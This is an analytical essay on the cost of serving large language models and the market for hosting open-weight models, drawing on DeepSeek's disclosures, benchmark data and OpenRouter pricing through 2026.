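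### Speed against cost

Erdil's full model adds stored context, experts and communication delays between chips. It assumes that each H100 rents for $2 an hour and reaches 70% of its advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of its advertised memory speed. Each exchange of results between chips takes at least 6.8 microseconds. In the main results, a small model also drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together and accepts 80%. The model doesn't account for idle time, so its cost estimates apply to a well-run service with plenty of customers.

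Adding chips speeds up each answer because each chip has a smaller part of the model to load, but the chips also spend longer exchanging data. Past a certain number, adding more slows the answer down. Erdil estimates that V3 can write at most 215 tokens per second for one user, on 14 H100s that serve nobody else. In a cheaper setup, 54 chips serve 247 users at 116 tokens per second each, for $1.10 per million tokens.

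Erdil checked a simpler version of the model against market data from 2024. The fastest host using Nvidia chips sold Meta's Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens. That speed was within a factor of two of the calculated maximum. Chip rental took more than half of what the customer paid, which left little margin for using the chips inefficiently. The full model implied that no host could match the best combination of speed and price without drafting or a similar trick.

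The fit is weaker evidence about which speed hosts will choose. Erdil selected one point on each curve by assuming that customers value a token in proportion to the third or fourth power of its speed, and chose the exponent to match market data. A token delivered twice as fast would then be worth 8 or 16 times as much. That may be true for a programmer waiting for code, but it hardly describes a company summarising documents overnight.

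### A day of DeepSeek's service

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, starting at noon Chinese time on 27 February. Each of its servers held eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China with slower links between chips.

| Item | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Servers in use, on average | 226.75 (1,814 chips) |
| Servers in use, at the peak | 278 (2,224 chips) |
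| Tokens read | 608 billion, including 342 billion whose stored context it reused |
| Tokens written | 168 billion |
| Writing speed for each user | 20–22 tokens per second |
| Cost of the chips for the day | $87,072 |
| Theoretical revenue for the day | $562,027 |

The cost is 1,814 chips multiplied by 24 hours and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes staff, research and training. DeepSeek calculated the theoretical revenue by applying R1's prices to every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists these prices per million tokens as 14 cents for prompt tokens with reusable context, 55 cents for other prompt tokens and $2.19 for output. About two-thirds of the theoretical revenue, or $368,000, came from output.

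DeepSeek's 545% profit margin is profit divided by cost. The margin is about 85% as a share of revenue, the usual measure for a cloud.

The company said its actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 was much cheaper than R1, DeepSeek's website and app were free, and paying customers got a discount at night. It did not publish the actual figure. DeepSeek needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the cost of its chips, so it could have earned far less than the theoretical amount and still made a profit on serving. Whether it made a profit depends on how many of its users paid.

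The Decoder reports that one server read about 73,700 tokens per second or wrote 14,800. At those speeds, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, a total that matches the reported average. By this estimate, writing cost about 30 cents per million tokens and reading about 6 cents, though the reading figure would be higher without reused context.

DeepSeek counted only the servers in use as demand rose and fell. A company that had to pay for the peak of 278 servers all day would have spent $106,752, or 23% more. A lab or a large cloud can use the spare chips for other work when demand is low, but a company that only serves models may have nothing else to run on them.

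### The reproduction on 96 rented chips

Two months later an outside team came close to DeepSeek's results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, ran V3 on 12 servers from a small provider called Atlas Cloud, each with eight H100s. They used separate groups of servers for reading prompts and writing answers, because new prompts otherwise interrupt answers in progress, and spread the model's experts across all the servers in each group.

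With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each server processed 52,300 input tokens per second or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. The outside team estimated the cost at 20 cents per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. In a test with longer contexts, closer to DeepSeek's conditions, token generation was 6.6% slower than in DeepSeek's published performance profile. The team used nine servers for that test, compared with 16 in the profile.

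The 20 cents is a cost under favourable conditions:

- It matches a rent of $2 per chip-hour for the writing servers alone. On the same basis, reading adds about 8.5 cents per million prompt tokens.
- The team tested reading and writing separately, and assumed in each test that the other stage never held things up.
- It arranged the experts to suit the test data, whereas real users change what they ask about.
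- Each user received a token about every 100 milliseconds. At that speed, a 20,000-token answer takes 33 minutes, compared with about 16 at DeepSeek's speed.

Even if real conditions doubled the cost, the test would still show that DeepSeek's efficiency did not depend on secret software or thousands of chips. The team used several programs that DeepSeek had published.

### Short and long answers on the same chips

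The formula in the opening section uses a fixed price per token to calculate the cost of an answer. But because of stored context, the price per token depends on the length of the answer. The SGLang test lets us estimate the size of this effect.

The nine writing servers have 72 chips, which cost $2 an hour each. In the test, each chip served 256 users with about 2,000 tokens of stored context each, or 512,000 tokens in total. A 1,750-token prompt with a 500-token answer produces about the same average context, because users are on average halfway through their answers. If the answers grow to 20,000 tokens, the average context rises to 11,750 tokens, and each chip has enough memory for only about 44 users.

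Each step then becomes faster because there are fewer tokens to process, but how much faster is uncertain. A step took 92 milliseconds in the test. It can't get much shorter than the 24 milliseconds a chip needs to read its whole memory, because the weights and the total stored context have not shrunk.

| | 500-token answers | 20,000-token answers, fast steps | 20,000-token answers, slow steps |
|---|---|---|---|
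| Users per chip | 256 | 44 | 44 |
| Time per step | 92 ms | 24 ms | 92 ms |
| Cost per million tokens written | $0.20 | $0.30 | $1.16 |
| Cost of writing one answer | 0.01 cents | 0.6 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Answers per day | 35 million | 570,000 | 150,000 |

The long answer is 40 times the length of the short one but costs roughly 60 to 230 times as much to write. Reading the prompt adds about 0.015 cents in every case, more than the cost of writing the short answer. Including the prompt, the long answer costs 25 to 95 times as much as the short one.

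A host that charges a flat price per token therefore earns a lower margin on long answers. At R1's price of $2.19, the margin after chip costs for writing would be 91% on the short answers and between 47% and 86% on the long ones. More test-time compute can raise a cloud's revenue from serving while lowering its profit margin.

### What serving costs in 2026

DeepSeek's disclosure and the SGLang test are both outdated as guides to current costs. By September 2025 the SGLang developers had moved to the GB200, a newer Nvidia chip that comes in racks of 72. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 13,386 output tokens per second per chip, 4.8 times the H100 result.

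The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures serving costs on many kinds of chip. It generally bases these on the hourly cost of a chip to a hyperscaler that owns it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts this cost in July 2026 at $1.17 for an H100, $1.73 for a B200 in an eight-chip server, and $2.31 for a GB300 in a rack of 72.

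| Date | Model | Chip | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | H800 | 20–22 | $0.30 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek V3 | H100 | about 10 | $0.20 |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek R1 | B200 | 50 | $0.56 |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek R1 | B200 | 125 | about $4 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 50 | $0.156 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the 2025 figures use a higher hourly cost and cover only writing. Speed explains why the R1 figures are higher for 2026 than for 2025. Patel and colleagues found that serving R1 at 2.5 times the speed made each token cost about seven times as much. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that, in another configuration, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

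*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) is the source of the June figure. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1, but on newer chips each token cost little more than a quarter of what it cost with R1 in February at the same speed.

Better software accounts for some of the fall in costs. Shan and colleagues found that the throughput of B200s running V4 Pro rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks, with no change to the chips. Drafting tokens ahead can save even more. In tests by Patel and colleagues, it cut the cost of running R1 on GB300s at 150 tokens per second for each user from $2.35 to 11 cents per million tokens.

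DeepSeek's V4 also merges the stored results of neighbouring tokens, which makes the stored context about 50 times smaller in a conversation of a million tokens. The penalty for long answers in the SGLang example would be much smaller on such a model.

The workload has changed too. AI agents write programs in long sessions of many short turns, and each turn relies on everything before it. vLLM (2026), the project behind another free serving program, describes AgentX, a benchmark built from real coding sessions. The median session has 43 turns, and the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. More than 96% of the input is context that the host can reuse if it has stored it.

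Memory is the scarce resource for this traffic. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran V4 Pro on an eight-chip B300 server with 384 sessions at once, and 91% of the context came from the chips' own memory. On a server with B200s, which have a third less memory, only 73% of the context came from the chips' own memory with 196 sessions, and the server had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

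The cost per token of agent traffic looks tiny because the total includes every input token, even reused ones. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* put the cost of serving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller model with 552 billion parameters, at about a tenth of a cent per million tokens, 56% less than in early October. At that rate, the median request costs about 0.014 cents. Assigning that whole cost to the request's 444 output tokens gives roughly 32 cents per million, though the published figure is so heavily rounded that the true number could be 50% higher or lower. The cost of an output token is therefore still in the range of early 2025, but the tokens now come from a better model, are generated about five times as fast and use a context dozens of times as long.

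### How much traffic fills an efficient deployment

In the SGLang test, 72 of the 96 chips generated output for about 18,400 users at once. Keeping those 72 fully used takes demand for 17 billion output tokens a day, about a tenth of DeepSeek's traffic in February 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, all 96 would cost $1.7 million a year. That is far too much for a hobbyist but a small expense for a company like CoreWeave, which has billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

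DeepSeek spread the experts over 18 servers for writing, so its average of about 131 writing servers amounts to roughly seven copies of this setup. A company with ten times DeepSeek's traffic would need about 70 copies, and batching would not make any of them cheaper. The savings from larger batches therefore run out at around a hundred chips for a model like R1.

Long answers make reasoning expensive, but by the same arithmetic they make it easier for a small host to reach that size. In the worked example, keeping the 72 chips full takes 35 million short answers a day, but at most 570,000 long ones. A host with a few thousand heavy users of a reasoning model could fill them, whereas a host serving short chat replies would need a mass audience.

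Newer hardware has not clearly raised the threshold. A GB300 rack has 72 chips and costs about $1.5 million a year at SemiAnalysis' hourly rate. It does best on ordinary requests at moderate speeds, where spreading the experts across many chips helps. For agent traffic, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that V4 Pro costs 54% more to serve on GB300 racks than on eight-chip B200 servers, at 50 tokens per second for each user. Quilici and colleagues found that the best arrangement for another model, MiniMax M3, ran each copy on two chips. They attribute part of the racks' poor results to unfinished software, so the racks could regain their advantage.

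The size and number of models are better arguments for scale than batching. The minimum depends on the size of the model, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on an eight-chip B200 server. Each model also needs its own deployment, so a host that offers 20 large models has to find enough customers for all 20. A hyperscaler with a catalogue of thousands has the same problem with its less popular models, but it has more customers to spread among them.

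Demand is also uneven. With 18,000 simultaneous users, random fluctuations largely cancel out, but the difference between day and night remains. The 23% that DeepSeek would have paid for idle servers is a reasonable first estimate of what flexible use of chips is worth. A host with customers in several time zones can recover some of it, even if it isn't a hyperscaler.

The largest advantage may be the cost of the chip. When comparing generations of chips, Erdil assumed that a third of a cloud's rental price is markup. A host that rents would then pay 50% more per chip-hour than the owner, and better batching would not remove the difference. If the owner is a hyperscaler, it earns that markup on tokens that an independent host sells, and could undercut the host with its own service. Neoclouds and hosts with their own chips avoid this markup, though they may pay more than a hyperscaler for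 chips, power and loans.

Skill is less of a barrier than it was. Patel and colleagues report that Together, Baseten and Fireworks use the same main techniques as the leading labs, and much of the software is free. Tuning a new model still takes good engineers, especially in the first weeks after its release, and differences in how well hosts do this can easily outweigh the cost advantage of owning the chips.

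### Sites and networks for training and serving

*DeepSeek Open Infra* (Srivathsun, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, slightly fewer than the 2,224 that served its users at the busiest time of day. Companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have much larger training clusters, with tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips, according to DeepSeek's own paper on hardware, which *Insights into DeepSeek V3英中对照版* reproduces in English and Chinese.

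Training and serving can use similar numbers of chips but need very different networks. In training, copies of a model learn from different text and must combine what they have learned, so the whole cluster repeatedly exchanges updates. Copies that serve users don't need to exchange anything, so DeepSeek could have put its roughly seven writing deployments in seven cities, each with its own servers for reading prompts, without slowing any answer.

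Serving a large model takes fast links among perhaps a hundred chips, while a leading training run takes them among many thousands. Each chip in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks can send 900 GB per second to the others, compared with 50 to 100 GB per second between separate servers. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU also come in rack-scale systems. The servers that read prompts must be close to those that write answers, because the host has to move all of the prompt's stored context between them before the answer can continue. Patel and colleagues calculate that R1 produces about 500 MB of this context for an 8,192-token prompt.

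Distance from the user matters less for long answers. A round trip to a distant data centre may take a tenth of a second, which a person notices in a spoken conversation but not while waiting 16 minutes for 20,000 tokens. An agent that takes 43 turns loses only about four seconds. The hyperscalers' many regional data centres are therefore less of an advantage for long reasoning than for voice or web search, unless customers want their data to stay in a particular country. A neocloud can build where power is cheap and serve reasoning models from there.

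A session with a long stored context is harder to move between data centres. If an agent's next request reaches a data centre that doesn't hold its context, the chips there must read 142,000 tokens again or wait for a copy to arrive. Hosts can avoid this by sending each session back to the same data centre, but that gives them less freedom to use spare chips elsewhere.

Owners of large training clusters can divide a cluster into hundreds of serving deployments when a training run ends, then recombine the chips for the next one. A smaller host with a hundred chips in each of ten cities can't combine them for a leading pre-training run, but it can still rent them out for generating answers during reinforcement learning.

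## Open-weight models: who hosts them and who profits

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and a hundred rented chips are enough to serve one efficiently, so dozens of companies can sell the same model at once. Customers gain from the competition, but it is less clear whether the hyperscalers do. They can sell the tokens themselves, rent chips to the companies that do, or lose the business to neoclouds and to DeepSeek's own service.

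### Why the price falls towards the cost of serving

Suppose ten companies host the same model and one of them charges far more than it costs to serve. Its customers can get identical weights elsewhere, often by changing one line in a program. A rival that charges slightly less takes the business and still makes money, so the price keeps falling until nobody can profitably go lower. Rival hosts can't push down the price of a closed model in this way, because only its lab and the lab's licensed partners can sell it.

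How much the host keeps at a given price depends on how busy its chips are:

margin = 1 − c/(u × p)

Here c is the cost per million tokens at full load, p is the price, and u is the fraction of capacity the host sells. A host with a full-load cost of 10 cents and a price of 40 cents keeps 75% of its revenue if it sells all its capacity, 50% if it sells half, and nothing if it sells a quarter.

Prices can also fall below average cost for a while, because a host that has already paid for this month's chips gains from any request that brings in more than the cost of the extra electricity it uses. When chips are scarce, their owner can rent them to someone else, which limits how cheaply a host can sell tokens. Over the long run, a host earns a margin only if it has something its rivals lack, such as cheaper chips, better software, steadier traffic, faster answers or contract terms that a bank's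 lawyers will accept.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for this effect in data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers one connection to more than 60 hosts and labs. In September 2025, 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, all at the same price.

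Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of that 5% may not be due to competition, because small models are both cheap to run and easy to host. The price gap between open and closed models was much larger. Weighted by use, open models cost $0.23 per million prompt tokens and closed models cost $1.86. Part of the difference covers the cost of training, which independent hosts of open models don't pay.

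### One model at many hosts

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026 and updated on 17 October, is an example of this competition. It uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each token. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that the weights carry the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. A host may copy, modify and sell the model without paying DeepSeek or asking permission, provided it keeps the copyright and licence notice with any copies. DeepSeek gives no warranty, so a host that promises reliable service takes on that risk itself.

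Some open-weight licences restrict commercial use, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* has a separate category for models released under them. If a licence requires hosts to pay or get permission, fewer of them can compete and the developer keeps some control over the price.

The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens on 8 October, from ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Hosts charge much less for input they can reuse from stored context. The "agent request" column shows what the median AgentX request would cost at each host's prices. That request has 142,000 input tokens, about 96% of them reusable, and 444 output tokens.

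| Host | New input | Reused input | Output | One agent request | Tokens per second | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 0.15 cents | no figure | not stated |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.004 | $0.42 | 0.15 cents | 145 | 8-bit |
| Relace | $0.018 | $0.01 | $1.00 | 0.19 cents | 23 | not stated |
| Atlas Cloud | $0.141 | $0.014 | $0.564 | 0.30 cents | 74 | 8-bit |
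| Decart | $0.09 | $0.018 | $0.18 | 0.30 cents | no figure | 4-bit |
| Fireworks | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 0.31 cents | 48 | not stated |
| Baseten | $0.30 | $0.007 | $1.20 | 0.32 cents | 166 | 8-bit |
| CoreWeave | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.65 | 0.55 cents | 189 | 8-bit |
| Alibaba | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 | 0.63 cents | 116 | not stated |
| Wafer | $0.045 | $0.044 | $1.20 | 0.68 cents | 94 | not stated |
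| AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | none below $0.30 | – | – | – | – | – |

A provider's price for new input is a poor guide to what a request costs. Wafer charges less than a third of DeepSeek's price for new input, but an agent request costs more than four times as much there because Wafer gives almost no discount on reused context. Fireworks, Baseten and Alibaba all charge DeepSeek's peak rate for new input and output at all hours. DeepSeek serves the same weights for half that rate off-peak, so customers who stay with the other hosts then must value something besides the weights.

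Nineteen companies in the listing charged less than 30 cents for new input, and none of them was a hyperscaler. The day after DeepSeek released its October update, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed 11 offers, none from a hyperscaler. ModelIndex.ai takes many of its prices from OpenRouter, so a cloud that sold the model only through its own catalogue would not appear.

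Listed prices also jump from day to day. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded six changes to OpenRouter's listing of the October version between 17 and 26 November. The output price went from 10.8 cents to 50, 15, 50, 60, 20 and 60 cents. overfeed.news attributes the changes to DeepSeek, but the listing was probably switching between hosts, since 60 cents is DeepSeek's usual off-peak price.

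There is much less evidence on whether the hosts' answers are equally good. Artificial Analysis gives the October version 45 points on its index of model quality, against a median of 19 for comparable models, but that score is for the model, not for each host. Hosts can make a model worse by storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. For an earlier DeepSeek model, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) also lists hosts' results on five basic checks. Relace and Sail Research passed all five and OpenInference passed three, though all three hosts used 4-bit weights. Five checks can catch a broken service but not a slightly worse one, so customers comparing prices can't be sure the hosts offer the same quality.

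### Use and revenue

Low prices have brought open models a lot of use but little money. In Nagle and Yue's data, which cover May to September 2025, open models handled 21% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million and DeepSeek's $76,000.

Nagle and Yue thought open models should have been used more, given their prices and benchmark scores. Qwen 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, they found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. They then simulated moving every customer of a closed model to an open one whenever one was both cheaper and better on the benchmark. In the simulation, average prices fell by about 70%, which they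 scaled up to savings of $24.8 billion a year for the whole market.

The $25 billion total extrapolates from a platform with just under 1% of the market to an estimate of the other 99%. It also counts the full price difference as a saving, although some customers surely had good reasons to pay it. Benchmarks don't measure reliability, support or how well a model works with a company's existing software. The finding is better evidence that customers care about these things than that they waste $25 billion.

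OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, and six of its nine most used models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six accounted for 53% of all tokens. A year earlier, the weekly total was 7.18 trillion and only one of the top nine was Chinese, according to 刘's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Yicai, 2026). The October version of V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion tokens in the November 2026 week, or 31% of the total. By early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put it at 77.8 trillion a week, after a 28% fall from the week before. A few large applications switching models could cause swings of that size.

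Spending is still distributed differently from token use. Coding accounts for 16.2% of the money spent on OpenRouter. 刘 gives Claude Opus 5.5 a 22% share of that coding spend and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, 10.1%. V4.1 Flash 1017 got 5.2%, despite its enormous token count.

All these figures come from OpenRouter customers, who use the platform to compare and switch between models and so are more likely than other customers to try a cheap one. The data also leave out traffic that goes straight to a lab, through a hyperscaler's catalogue, to a company's private servers or to a consumer app. This is a serious gap in the evidence on the clouds, because it excludes most of what AWS, Azure and Google Cloud would sell. Nagle and Yue argue that the bias makes their estimate of unused potential conservative. That seems right for ordinary businesses, but leaving out firms that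 run open models on their own servers tends to raise the estimate.

### Falling prices and the number of competitors

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) provides a longer price series, combining the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter with 62 records of important price changes since 2020. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and Google charged 10 cents for the much better Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, a 600-fold fall.

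Du divides models into three price tiers and fits a curve of steady exponential decline to each:

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50–$5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The curves fit badly, and defining the tiers by price distorts the result. A flagship model whose price falls below $5 leaves the flagship tier, so the remaining prices look stable even if the cost of a given level of quality is falling. The economy figure is more useful as a rough guide for hosts. If the price halves every 1.10 years, a host has to sell about 1.9 times as many tokens each year to keep its revenue constant.

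Du also finds less concentration among the companies that make models. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. But competition between model makers is weak evidence of competition between clouds, because fifty labs could all serve their models from three companies' data centres.

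DeepSeek's R1, the most telling example in Du's data, entered the market at 55 cents per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning reflected market power, not cost. The comparison shows that customers could pay a small fraction of o1's price once somebody published a comparable model, though it does not prove that o1 was as cheap to run as R1.

### Whose data centres serve Chinese models

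OpenRouter's ranking counts tokens by model, so it does not show how much of the computing takes place in China. Once DeepSeek has published the weights, an American company can run them in Texas without sending DeepSeek any data or money. The hosts listed for V4.1 Flash include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and StreamLake and the American companies CoreWeave, DigitalOcean, Fireworks and Baseten. A host's chips may also be outside its home country, since Alibaba has data centres abroad and a small host may rent from anyone.

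By default, OpenRouter spreads requests among a model's hosts according to price, as Nagle and Yue explain. DeepSeek's low charge for reused context should therefore win it much of the agent traffic, at least outside peak hours. Customers who refuse to send data to China use other hosts, all of which compete against DeepSeek's price.

Hyperscalers, including Google, also serve Chinese models. But neoclouds now sell tokens as well as renting out chips. CoreWeave sells V4.1 Flash directly, and so does Atlas Cloud, whose chips the SGLang developers rented in 2025 to reproduce DeepSeek's results. When a hyperscaler loses such a sale to a neocloud, it loses both the token revenue and the chip rental income.

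### When renting chips is cheaper than paying per token

A firm that uses an open model heavily can skip the hosts and rent chips itself. It breaks even when

share of capacity used = cost per request at full load ÷ price per request

SemiAnalysis' figures put the cost of serving the median agent request with V4.1 Flash at about 0.032 cents in early October and 0.014 cents in November for a hyperscaler that owns its chips. A firm that rents chips also pays the cloud's markup, which Erdil assumes adds 50%. The table compares the resulting cost with October token prices.

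| Alternative to renting | Price per request | Use needed at early October costs | Use needed at November costs | November costs, at half the benchmark's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | 0.15 cents | 32% | 14% | 28% |
| Fireworks | 0.31 cents | 16% | 7% | 14% |
| CoreWeave | 0.55 cents | 9% | 4% | 8% |

Renting is harder to justify if a firm uses the model only during office hours. A 40-hour week is 24% of all hours, so a firm that runs the model at half the benchmark's efficiency can't reach the 28% utilization it needs, even if its staff keep the chips full during every working hour. To reach it, the firm would need overnight jobs or offices in other time zones.

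The number of requests needed to break even is a second obstacle. A server with eight B200s rents for about $182,000 a year, based on SemiAnalysis' July cost per chip plus the same markup. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, that money buys 326,000 requests a day, or roughly 7,600 median coding sessions. If the firm also needs one engineer at $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the break-even more than doubles to about 685,000 requests a day. A large software company could generate that many, but most businesses couldn't.

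The November cost is rounded, so the percentages based on it could be off by half. The risk to a firm that rents servers is clearer. If it signs a one-year rental, it keeps paying the same amount even if token prices halve, and it needs spare capacity in case a server fails. So for most firms, the main reasons to host a model themselves are control over their data and the freedom to modify the model. When they rent a hyperscaler's chips to do this, the hyperscaler earns income that does not appear in any token ranking.

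### Ord's argument: chips over weights

In early 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord considered what would happen if labs stopped scaling up pre-training and put the extra computing power into answering users instead. He concluded, among other things, that open weights would matter less. Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still pays for the computing behind every answer. If each answer needs a hundred times as much computing, the running costs far exceed the saving. The same applies to a thief who steals the weights of a closed model.

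In the opening section's invented example, free weights would save a user 83% of the cost of a 500-token answer, but only 11% of the cost of a 20,000-token one. In the second case, the user mainly lacks chips, so chip owners gain.

Ord also expected the change to leave more room for smaller companies. Software favours large companies because development is expensive and each extra customer costs almost nothing. If every answer is expensive, a company with ten times the customers has about ten times the costs, so its size helps it less. On this argument, the change would benefit chip owners in general, not the three biggest in particular.

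Ord's argument depends on the total bill for running models, so falling token prices don't necessarily weaken it. R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens in early 2025, while V4.1 Flash's costs 60 cents off-peak, so the price of a 20,000-token answer has fallen from 4.4 cents to 1.2. But people now use far more tokens, and OpenRouter's weekly volume grew 29-fold in a year. Even if the chips needed per token fell by three-quarters, that growth would require about seven times as many chips.

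Small, efficient models are a bigger problem for the argument. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reproduces a post by Artificial Analysis, which found that V4.1 Flash outscored DeepSeek's own V4 Pro with a third of the parameters and at about a quarter of the price per token. V4.1 Flash does rely on test-time compute. The October version generated 210 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' tests, against a median of 140 million for comparable models. But it uses 16 billion parameters per token, compared with R1's 37 billion. That efficiency comes from the model's design and training, and DeepSeek gives it away with the weights. Ord's comparison holds the cost of running a model fixed, but better weights reduce that cost.

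Ord's starting assumption, that gains from pre-training would end, has also failed, at least for now. Pre-training at OpenAI improved faster in 2026 than in the years before, so the weights of a leading model contain more expensive work than Ord's scenario allowed. Ord treated the end of these gains as one possibility among several.

Open weights have become more valuable to customers since 2025, because customers can get a good model at the price its cheapest host charges. Ord's conclusion holds up better for the hosts. They all have V4.1 Flash, so a host gains its advantage from cheap chips rather than from the model.

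### Why a provider might think for too long

Customers usually pay for every token, including the hidden reasoning, but the provider often decides how long the model reasons. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, built a model of the incentives this creates. Each provider has its own AI model and chooses a level of test-time compute, written θ. More compute gives quality q(θ) at cost c(θ) and price p(θ). Users compare providers by

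value to the user = q(θ) − p(θ)

and a provider earns its market share times p(θ) − c(θ). The key assumption is that this profit per request rises with the amount of compute, as it does when a provider adds a fixed percentage to its costs.

Their example has two providers that each add 25%, and a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider gets 70% of answers right at a cost of 25 cents, or 90% at a cost of $1:

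| First provider's setting | Worth to the user | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | $1.40 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| High compute | $1.80 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The second provider's best offer gains the user only 38 cents, so the first provider wins with either setting. It chooses high compute, which quadruples its profit, even though the extra accuracy costs 75 cents to produce and is worth only 40 cents to the user. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that when users always pick the best value, the strongest provider takes the whole market and raises its compute as far as it can while still beating its rivals' best offer.

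They then simulated markets with real models answering school mathematics problems. With nine small models that did not reason at length, competition wasted 16% of the possible combined gain. Providers could generate up to 64 answers and submit the best. They generated 16 on average at equilibrium, compared with the efficient choice of two under an auction the researchers designed. With three reasoning models, the loss was only about 0.6%, so the experiment gives little evidence that today's reasoning models waste much of their users' money. All the models were small, and the researchers chose the 25% markup and the value assigned to accuracy.

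Open-weight hosting should further reduce the overuse of test-time compute. The strongest provider can use too much only because its rivals have worse models. If 19 companies host V4.1 Flash at similar cost, a host that makes the model think for too long loses its customers to one that doesn't. A lab with a clearly better closed model has much more room to use excess compute, and so does a cloud that shares in the revenue from that model.

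The theory also leaves out chip shortages. In the earlier example of 72 H100s serving a DeepSeek model, short answers sold at R1's output price would bring in about $35,000 a day after chip costs. Long answers would bring in only $3,000 to $21,000, because the chips can serve far fewer users. A provider with idle chips gains from longer answers, but one that is turning customers away, as the hyperscalers were in October 2026, earns more by keeping answers short.

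### What reaches the hyperscalers

Token sales of open-weight models are probably a minor business for the three clouds. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, all the OpenRouter traffic of V4.1 Flash 1017 in early December would have brought in about $0.8 million a week with the AgentX share of reused context, or $12 million with no reuse. AWS alone takes in about $3.5 billion a week. OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, so the total for open models is many times larger, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to rival AWS's revenue. Amazon's Bedrock offers many open-weight models, but most of its sales come from closed ones.

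Chip rental is the more plausible source of profit. By a rough estimate from Erdil's figures, a little over half of each dollar that customers paid independent hosts in 2024 went to chip rental. If a third of the rental price is markup, the chips' owner keeps about 17 cents of that dollar before overheads. A hyperscaler that sold the same tokens itself would keep about 67 cents after the 33-cent cost of the chips, but it would have to win the customer from 19 cheaper companies and absorb the loss when the chips stood idle. The host takes on those risks when it rents the chips under a minimum-payment contract.

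The 17 cents go to a neocloud if the host rents from one, and to the host if it owns its chips. Price listings don't show who owns the hardware, so the hyperscalers' share of this income is unknown. That share may hardly matter during a shortage, because a cloud that has already sold all its capacity earns little extra when an open-weight host also wants to rent, except that the added demand keeps rental prices high.

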